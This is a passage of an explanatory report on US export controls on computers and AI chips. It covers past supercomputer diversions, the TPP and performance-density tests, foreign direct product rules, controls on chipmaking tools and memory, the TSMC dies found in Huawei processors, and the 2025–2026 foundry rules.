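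The Energy Department filled part of that gap with a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed. According to GAO's summary, the study concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other country's, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. They would help Russia less because it had more test experience. Personal computers could be enough for a country designing its first, simple weapon.

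### American computers in weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules made exporters largely responsible for deciding whether a sale needed a licence. They had to judge whether a customer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. According to GAO, the government issued 395 computer licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997.

After the United States had refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work, IBM machines (17 by GAO's count, 16 by McLoughlin and Fergusson's) reached Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiations settled for Russia's promise to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. Silicon Graphics computers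 also went to a second Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, and the company later pleaded guilty.

In February 1997 a Sun Microsystems server left the United States for China through a reseller in Hong Kong. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, the paperwork named a Chinese scientific institute as the customer and "city electricity" as the purpose. The server actually went to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university in Changsha that also used the civilian-sounding name Changsha Institute of Science and Technology. It was rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, below the limit for a civilian buyer but above the limit for a military one, so the false customer name was enough to make an illegal sale look lawful.

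The server returned to the United States that November. Sun and two of its Hong Kong subsidiaries later paid $291,000 to settle charges over this sale and others to China and Egypt, as China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale* reports. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the charges.

William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the case showed that "the system works". The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* (1997) disputed this. Officials found and recovered the server, but the military institute had it for months. Detecting one diversion also doesn't show how many others went undetected.

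GAO found in 1998 that inspectors visiting after delivery could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for. China did not allow such visits until June 1998, and by mid-November officials had completed one under the new agreement. The Cox Committee, which the House of Representatives set up to investigate transfers of technology to China, concluded in 1999 that Chinese buyers had got round the controls and that American officials had not monitored them properly. It also found that Chinese users were linking slower computers to get more power.

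The committee wanted tougher inspections, but the Clinton administration thought it wasteful to visit every site regardless of the owner's business. A 1997 law already required inspection of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a Tier 3 country. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding, some for computers that no longer needed a licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

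The university in Changsha later built some of the world's fastest supercomputers. From June 2013 its Tianhe-2 led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking by speed at solving a large set of equations. It reached 33.9 petaflops, or nearly 34,000 trillion operations per second, with 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. In February 2015 BIS put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying it believed they had used Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine for nuclear explosives work. The university had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with newer Intel chips, but Intel confirmed in April that the US government had refused it a licence. Intel could still sell the same kinds of processors to other customers in China.

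In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops. Its 40,960 processors were all designed in China. The refusal 14 months earlier cannot have started this project. That is too little time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, and a smaller Sunway computer with Chinese processors had been running since 2011. The refusal may have strengthened support for later projects.

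TaihuLight proved that Chinese engineers could build the world's highest-ranked supercomputer without American processors. But it was much weaker at work that depends on moving data, scoring 0.37 petaflops on a companion test of such work, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Programs written for Intel processors also had to be adapted to run on it, so its chips could not directly replace the Intel chips that ordinary Chinese data centres kept buying. Its builders did not say which foundry had made the processors, so the machine is weak evidence about China's ability to manufacture chips.

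The Tianhe-2 upgrade is better evidence about substitution because its engineers had to replace a specific foreign part. By 2018 they had replaced the Intel accelerators with Chinese ones and raised the machine's speed to 61 petaflops, though they kept its Intel Xeon processors. The refusal probably delayed the upgrade by two or three years but did not prevent it.

The Stanford test's lower bound includes the fastest computers that a country builds for itself. Taken literally, the test left no speed at which a limit on China made sense from June 2016 until at least 2018, when an American machine took the lead. (Chinese centres later stopped entering their newest machines in the ranking.) But the test accounts only for speed, not for how many computers a country can build. A country that can equip one weapons laboratory with its own processors may still have too few for thousands of other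 users.

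## Which chips need a licence today?

Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends mostly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic the chip can do, and performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and so do some less powerful chips with a high performance density. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, falls just outside both tests, but it has needed a licence since April 2025 because of its fast memory and links.

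### The October 2022 test

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it met two conditions together:

- Its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.

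The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both. For example, 300 trillion operations at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give 4,800. If a chip's formats give different products, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the chip's speed for "dense" arithmetic. Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros.

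Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 16 gives 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. Both figures are so close to the test's thresholds that BIS probably drew the test around this chip. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed, but its slower links took it outside the test. Nvidia did the same with the H800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. The H800 had more than three times the arithmetic speed needed to meet the first condition, but it did not meet the second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

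Slow links between chips delay training, but engineers can recover some of the lost time by sending data while the chips are still calculating. A year after setting the 2022 limits, BIS said it had learned that some chips the limits didn't cover were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

### The October 2023 test

In its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition on links, so a chip with enough arithmetic needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. It also replaced the old speed calculation, which exporters had found ambiguous, with TPP:

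TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the number of these operations because the industry counts each one as two. Specification sheets normally include the doubling, so an exporter can multiply the advertised dense speed by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up the figures for all of them.

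The new definition uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The 2022 rule used the bit length of an operation's longest input or output. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading of that rule could have doubled their scores.

The exporter calculates performance density by dividing the TPP by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area covers logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that factories use at roughly 16 nanometres and below. Silicon with older, flat transistors does not count, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon of that type.

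| TPP | Performance density | Status of a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Any other combination | | Outside both paragraphs |

Data-centre chips in 3A090.a need a licence for export to China. For chips in 3A090.b, the 2023 rule created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence. The law firm alert *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) called this range a "gray zone" because BIS could restrict the chips later.

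BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main limit, but would still need a licence because its density would remain about 19. To fall below 1,600 TPP and avoid the licence requirement, a piece with that density would have to be smaller than about 82 square millimetres, a tenth of the H100's area. A buyer could still match one H100 with ten such pieces, but the packaging, memory and wiring needed to make them work together would make this expensive.

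The figure of 5.92 matches a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one piece. A smaller chip with at least as much TPP per square millimetre also needs a licence if its TPP is 1,600 or more.

Chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres face looser rules. Below 4,800 TPP they are outside 3A090, whatever their density. At 4,800 or more they are covered, but exporters can use the notification procedure. BIS wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer chips as they improved. But the exemption depends partly on how the seller describes the product, and a chip sold for gaming can still do AI work in a server.

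A general-purpose computer falls under 4A090 even if it contains only one 3A090 chip. BIS rejected a commenter's request to exempt such computers, because buyers could then get restricted chips by importing them inside other products. BIS does not treat routers or specialised machines such as DNA sequencers as computers for this purpose.

In December 2024 the chip entry gained a third paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Most weaker processors fall under a separate entry, 3A991, which starts at 8 trillion operations a second. Exporting them to North Korea, for example, requires a licence, but exporting them to most civilian buyers in China does not.

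The 2022 test applied only to China, but the 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries. The November 2026 rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies.

### Four chips worked through

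The table applies the 2023 test to three Nvidia data-centre chips and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |

Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 gives a sparse speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. The dense speed is half that, or 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. As an independent check, the November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758.

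The A100 and H100 fall under 3A090.a on TPP alone, as do the A800 and H800, which have the same TPP as the A100 and H100 respectively. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or a little over 1%, below the 2,400 threshold. It could still have fallen under 3A090.b with a density of 3.2 or more, but its density is 2.9.

The RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card, went on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued its first test. It could do more arithmetic per second than the A100, but it needed no licence for China at the time because it had no fast links to other chips. The 2023 rule dropped that condition, and the card's TPP was too high for the consumer exemption. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its high performance density did not trigger a licence requirement because Nvidia sold it for gaming.

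### The H20 and the April 2025 requirement

Nvidia prepared three data-centre chips for China soon after the October 2023 rule, and the trade press published their specifications that November. Each chip was just under a different limit. The H20 had a TPP just below 2,400. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912, so its density had to be below 3.2, and was about 3.1. The L2, a much smaller chip, had a higher density of about 5.2, but its TPP of 1,544 was below the 1,600 at which the density limit starts to apply.

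The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off or slowed down. The idle parts still count towards the chip's area, which keeps its density low. A smaller chip with the same capacity would have been cheaper to make, but its density would have reached 3.2 at any area below 740 square millimetres, so Nvidia had a regulatory reason to use more silicon than it needed.

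Nvidia did not have to cut the H20's memory or links, because the 2023 test measured neither. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. Its links run at the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100's, faster than those of the H800 it replaced.

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 without changing either number in the 2023 test. It told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence for China. The EAR allow BIS to impose such a requirement when it sees a risk that a product will go to a prohibited use. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

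The letter covered what the published test had missed. It also made the rules harder to follow, because other chip designers could not look up the limit in the Commerce Control List.

### What TPP leaves out

The H20 shows how much TPP can miss. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but it can be faster at writing an answer for a single user. The language model described earlier, with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 gigabytes. Two H20s can hold it and read it at a combined 8 terabytes a second, so they need 17.5 milliseconds for each word or fragment of a word. Two H100s read at 6.7 terabytes a second and need about 21 milliseconds. (Both figures leave out the time the chips spend communicating.)

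That advantage disappears when the work needs more arithmetic. Before a model answers, it has to process the user's question and any attached documents, which it can do many words at a time. Processing a document of 10,000 word fragments takes about 1,400 trillion operations. At full speed, the two H20s would need 4.7 seconds and the two H100s would need 0.7 seconds.

Serving many users at once also favours the H100, because the chips can read each parameter once and use it for everyone. Arithmetic speed starts to limit the two H20s at about 37 simultaneous users, while the two H100s could in theory serve about 295 before reaching that limit. In practice memory may run out first, since the chips also have to store each user's conversation. Once the model is loaded, the two H20s have 52 gigabytes free and the two H100s only 20. The H20 is therefore strongest where conversations are long and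 users relatively few.

For training, a company would need nearly seven H20s to do as much arithmetic as one H100 in the same time. But the line between training and running a model is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write large numbers of answers and then adjust it according to how good the answers are. Much of that work is writing the answers, which suits the H20.

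TPP also doesn't measure energy use. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the H20 uses almost four times as much energy for the same amount of arithmetic. A buyer with cheap electricity may accept that. Software also affects a chip's value. The H20 runs programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software. A company that switches to a Chinese chip with a higher TPP may have to rewrite its programs and may get less useful work from the chip at first.

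Even so, TPP is a reasonable first measure if the main concern is training large models. It is easy to calculate and works for chips of very different designs. A test based on actual AI programs would better measure what buyers care about, but officials would have to choose the programs, and the results would change whenever someone improved the software.

### The January 2026 ceiling

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added memory bandwidth to its published limits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 2023 limits still decide which chips fall under 3A090, and those chips have a realistic chance of a licence only if they are below the new limits.

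BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it has the same TPP of 15,832, but its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's published speed for the MI325X gives a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the ceiling, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. The small margin suggests that BIS chose the ceiling to fit products already on sale.

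Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits. It does about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, and reads its memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second. Applications to sell it to China still face a presumption of denial.

Because a chip must pass on both measures, Nvidia could not repeat the H20 approach by slowing a Blackwell chip's arithmetic and leaving its memory at full speed. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it issued the rule. It capped exports of each product to China at half the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have no allowance.

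The H20 is below both ceilings, but the new policy does not suit it well because Nvidia made the chip for China and its licence requirement comes from the 2025 letter rather than 3A090.

The numerical limits have one gap, because BIS counts memory that a chip reaches over an external link as part of its interconnect bandwidth, which has no ceiling. Applicants must declare that bandwidth, along with the chip's memory capacity and peak power use, so officials could still refuse a licence because of the bandwidth.

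### Should the limits move?

The main limit has stayed at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since October 2022, while the best chips have become much faster. That limit is 96% of the TPP of Nvidia's A100 but only 13% of that of the newer B200.

A fixed limit makes sense if the concern is what a given amount of computing power can do. A chip that can help design a missile remains just as useful for that purpose when Nvidia sells a faster one elsewhere. A fixed limit also widens the American lead automatically as new chips come out, and it gives companies a stable figure to plan around.

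Consumer products eventually exceed a fixed limit, as they did with MTOPS. The RTX 4090 already had a TPP above 4,800 in the week the first chip rule appeared. The consumer exemption has only postponed the problem, because it stops at 4,800 too. The RTX 5090, the gaming card that followed in 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700.

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a chip below a fixed limit becomes more useful each year. If the aim is to deny a particular capability, that is a reason to lower the limit over time.

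The argument for raising the limit is mainly commercial. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act requires controls to be evaluated continually so that they do not harm American technological leadership. Refusing to sell chips that China can already make in quantity costs American companies revenue without denying China much. BIS agreed to review its limits regularly but gave no schedule or formula.

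But raising the limit can give Chinese buyers a large and immediate gain. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, and buyers keep the chips even if BIS later lowers the limit again. If buyers know that a limit will be lowered, they stock up first. BIS gave this as a reason for putting the 2022 rule into force quickly, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

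BIS would also have to choose a benchmark for a moving limit. If it used the best American chip, the limit would rise with every new Nvidia generation, even if Chinese factories made no progress. Using the best chip China can produce in quantity would be closer to the Stanford study's lower bound and easier to defend, since a sale would then add less to what Chinese buyers could get at home. But BIS would need good evidence about Chinese production, and China would have an incentive to exaggerate its output.

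The case for reviewing the limit regularly is stronger than the case for raising it automatically. Without review, a limit falls behind the market, but a formula tied to American progress would give up the lead the controls are meant to protect.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits the total computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, as well as the performance of each chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the limit of 12 million TPP can apply to one data centre or to several linked ones. That is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s, so a customer can use fewer of the faster chips without a licence, but the total computing power allowed is the same.

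## How do the controls reach factories outside the United States?

Limits on Nvidia's sales would achieve little if a Chinese company could design an equally fast chip and order it from TSMC. Neither company is American, and the chip would never pass through the United States. The US government claims authority over the sale anyway, because TSMC's factories run on American tools and software. It also restricts sales of those tools to China so that Chinese foundries can't easily take TSMC's place. It has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of their own chipmaking tools too.

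### The foreign direct product rule

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI accelerator with a TPP of 5,000 and fast links to other chips, and sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can cover the finished chip if TSMC made it directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was produced with such technology. An etching machine from the American company Lam Research can be enough, even if TSMC bought it lawfully years ago.

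The rule covers only some of what such a plant makes. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each version of the rule applies to a particular combination of products, destinations, users or uses. Whether TSMC needed a licence for the Shanghai order therefore depends on when it shipped the chips.

The May 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule covered only chips designed by Huawei and its listed affiliates, so Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips anyone had designed, if Huawei or a listed affiliate was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, but it could still fill a Shanghai company's order if that company had no connection with Huawei.

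In October 2022 BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. TSMC now needed a licence to send the accelerator to China, whoever had ordered it. BIS also widened the existing version for certain organisations on the Entity List.

The two versions of the foreign direct product rule that BIS added in December 2024 apply to chipmaking tools. They cover foreign machines made with US technology and machines containing a part, such as a chip, that required US technology to make. Since nearly every modern machine contains chips, the rules can apply to a South Korean tool with no American parts. BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

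American officials can't inspect a Taiwanese factory at will, but they can fine its owner or cut it off from American tools, spare parts and software. TSMC would lose far more from that than from turning away a Chinese customer. This threat works only while factories depend on American technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) described it as extremely challenging to make chips above the limits without that technology.

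### Machines, parts and people

The foreign direct product rule can stop TSMC from making the Shanghai company's chip, but SMIC could still make it in China if it had the equipment. BIS therefore restricts the machines that an advanced factory needs.

EUV lithography machines have never reached a Chinese chip factory, because the Dutch government has not let ASML deliver one. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine their light through a thin film of water. A factory can use them to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but each exposure has to line up with the last. The rules therefore distinguish among immersion machines partly by overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another.

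Between exposures, the factory etches the wafer and uses deposition machines to lay down films that may be only a few atoms thick. Repeated exposures require more etching and deposition, so a factory without EUV depends even more on these tools. BIS restricted some deposition equipment in 2022. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added lithography, etching and other tools. In December 2024, BIS added another 24 types of equipment.

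BIS also controls ordinary goods if they are going to an advanced factory. Since October 2022, an exporter that knows a Chinese factory makes such chips has needed a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR, even a valve. The 2022 definition covered three kinds of production:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below;
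- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 or more layers.

A Chinese factory making 28-nanometre chips can still buy many of the same machines. Exporters therefore have to find out what a factory makes, and companies asked BIS to name the advanced factories. BIS agreed that naming them would help, and in December 2024 it added more of them to the Entity List. It also published eight new warning signs for exporters. One concerns an older factory connected by a bridge or tunnel to an advanced one, because a machine delivered to the older factory can process wafers for the advanced one.

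The controls on parts and servicing affect machines that Chinese factories already own. Chipmaking machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, as Soviet buyers of smuggled Western equipment found. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they handle only foreign goods. When this rule appeared in October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule.

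A year later BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries. According to Mondaq, BIS didn't want to make it too hard for them to keep those jobs. Their employers still need any licences that apply to their shipments. An American engineer can now service a machine for ASML if the sale is lawful, but can't do the same work for a Chinese toolmaker without a licence.

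### High-bandwidth memory

A Chinese foundry that could make a fast processor would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it in South Korea with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule covers their products too.

Under the December 2024 rule, a stack of HBM needs a licence to be shipped to China if its bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. HBM3, the kind in the H100, moves up to 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which puts it at more than three times the limit. Because the limit is set per square millimetre, a supplier can't avoid it by selling smaller stacks.

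The limit applies to HBM sold separately. Once the memory is packaged with a processor, whether the product needs a licence usually depends on the rules for the processor. The H20 therefore remained outside the published limits after December 2024, even though it contains HBM. Buyers could potentially get the memory by removing it from finished products, though that is laborious and can damage the stacks.

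### What the Netherlands and Japan control

The American government negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict ASML and Tokyo Electron, and both countries issued controls under their own laws. The United States could have relied on the foreign direct product rule instead.

| Government | Equipment needing a licence for China | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 types, including tools for lithography, cleaning, deposition and etching | 23 July 2023 |
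| Netherlands | Immersion DUV machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, and some deposition tools | 1 September 2023 |
| Netherlands | Two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i | 7 September 2024 |
| Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection tools | 1 April 2025 |

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan names China as the target of its controls. Japan requires licences for exports worldwide, with a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions. An article on Mondaq described the American tool controls of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, but the rules still differed. The United States claimed control over immersion lithography machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they contained American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. This covered ASML's 1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch rules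 did not yet restrict. A year later the Dutch government began requiring export licences for both models, so ASML now applies to it instead of the American government.

The remaining differences mostly concern customers and services. The Dutch and Japanese rules list machines and technology, but have no equivalent of the broad American restriction on what citizens may do. The two governments also do not automatically adopt American additions to the Entity List. A Japanese company can therefore sometimes sell an unlisted machine to a Chinese factory that an American competitor may not supply.

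### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

TSMC had publicly stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US government.

The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer connected with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

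In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. The newer Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors. Allen reported that about three-quarters survived packaging, which would leave roughly 750,000 processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the number of dies at about 2.9 million. Neither figure comes from a published audit of TSMC's orders.

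Banning Huawei by name did not stop TSMC from making chips for it, because another company placed the order. The limits on chip performance also failed, although TSMC knew the manufacturing process and the die size. The January 2025 foundry rule described how a customer could hide a chip's purpose, without naming the companies. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a design file, and even with the file a foundry may find it hard to work out the chip's speed. A customer can also have another company package several modest dies into one powerful processor.

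In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By 2025, it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. The 2023 warning did not help foundries check customers' claims about those chips.

### The foundry rule

Since the January 2025 rule, a foundry that makes a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for a data centre, whether or not the particular order looks suspicious. The foundry needs a licence unless it can overcome that presumption. The same applies to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips for others.

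The rule offered three ways to do this:

- The designer was "approved", meaning that BIS had checked it and put it on a public list, or "authorized" because it met conditions on where it was based and gave the foundry information about itself.
- The foundry packaged the chip outside China and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved OSAT packaged the chip and confirmed the same thing. For chips without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

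Foundries calculate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the density that the manufacturing process can achieve. A 400-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 90 million transistors in a square millimetre counts as 36 billion, even if the designer left some of the space empty. Foundries then add the totals for all the dies in a package. The number is easier to check than TPP because the foundry does not need to know what the circuit does.

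The presumption also covers many products that have nothing to do with data centres. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip that TSMC began making in 2025, has 19 billion transistors. It fell under the presumption because of its 3-nanometre process, but confirmation of its transistor count could overcome the presumption. The added paperwork may have been modest overall. PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* cites a BIS estimate of 375 extra licence applications a year, about 1% of the total BIS handled in fiscal 2023.

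In November 2026 BIS removed the two routes based on transistor counts for designers in about 45 countries, including China and the five countries newly subject to chip licensing, such as Malaysia and Singapore. According to National Law Review, the change applies if either the designer or its ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. Such designers now generally have to be approved or authorized. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the change by opening a design office in Taiwan, and Xiaomi can no longer rely on its phone chip's transistor count.

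A foundry or OSAT now also needs a licence to ship 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, not just to China, if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. Otherwise, a Chinese designer could have the chips delivered to a company in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says the November rule tries to close three routes to computing power: smuggling, renting, and foreign manufacture of Chinese designs.

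The change also affects companies with no Chinese connection. Only designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries can be authorized, and Holland & Knight points out that Israel is not among them. Israeli designers therefore need BIS approval to avoid disruption. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies would lose a quick way to handle orders from designers in other countries.

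Eligible designers were meant to hold "authorized" status only while BIS examined their applications for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for applying from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant can count as authorized for 180 days. BIS expected the extra time to produce about 20 more approved designers.

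The new rule would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place, since TSMC would have had to treat the die as restricted whatever Sophgo said. But BIS still has to decide which designers to trust. A dishonest designer in an eligible country could submit a Chinese company's design as its own, and the foundry might not find out until someone took apart the finished product.

### China's tool purchases

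SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, publishes yearly figures for spending on chipmaking equipment in China. The figures include purchases by foreign-owned factories there and purchases from Chinese toolmakers.

| Year | Equipment spending in China | Main new controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | United States, October |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | Japan, July; Netherlands, September; United States, October |
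| 2024 | $49.6 billion | Netherlands, September; United States, December |

Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose by 75% in the two years after the first countrywide rule, and made up about 42% of the world total in 2024. Some of this was stockpiling. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024, shortly before the Netherlands restricted the two older immersion models. ASML was also filling earlier Chinese orders that it had lacked the capacity to deliver.

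These figures show that the controls left a very large trade open, but not that they failed, because factories making older chips can buy most of the equipment legally. Some machines sold for older chips, however, can also help make advanced ones. In October 2025 the House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022. It blamed differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules for part of the trade and called for wider countrywide bans.

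A countrywide control is easier to apply, because the seller needs to know only what the machine is and where it is going. But it also denies equipment to factories that make chips for cars and washing machines. An entity-based control spares those factories but depends on knowing who the buyer is. BIS charged Applied Materials with sending equipment through South Korea to SMIC, which is on the Entity List, without the required licences. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million to settle.

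A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Applied Materials expected the change to cost it $600 million in sales over the following year. But in November, after a trade agreement with China, BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. PRIA lists a 2026 government document extending the suspension, so listed companies can probably still buy through subsidiaries.

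Some members of Congress want to replace more of the entity-based controls with countrywide ones. The MATCH Act, introduced in 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict servicing at leading Chinese chipmakers. As introduced, it would give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States applied its own to their companies. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

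### Objections from toolmakers and allies

American toolmakers complain that they lose sales to foreign competitors when a control applies only to them. If Applied Materials can't supply a deposition machine but Tokyo Electron can, the Chinese factory gets its machine anyway and the American company has less money for research. This objection is strong for tools that several countries make, but weak for EUV machines, which only ASML sells.

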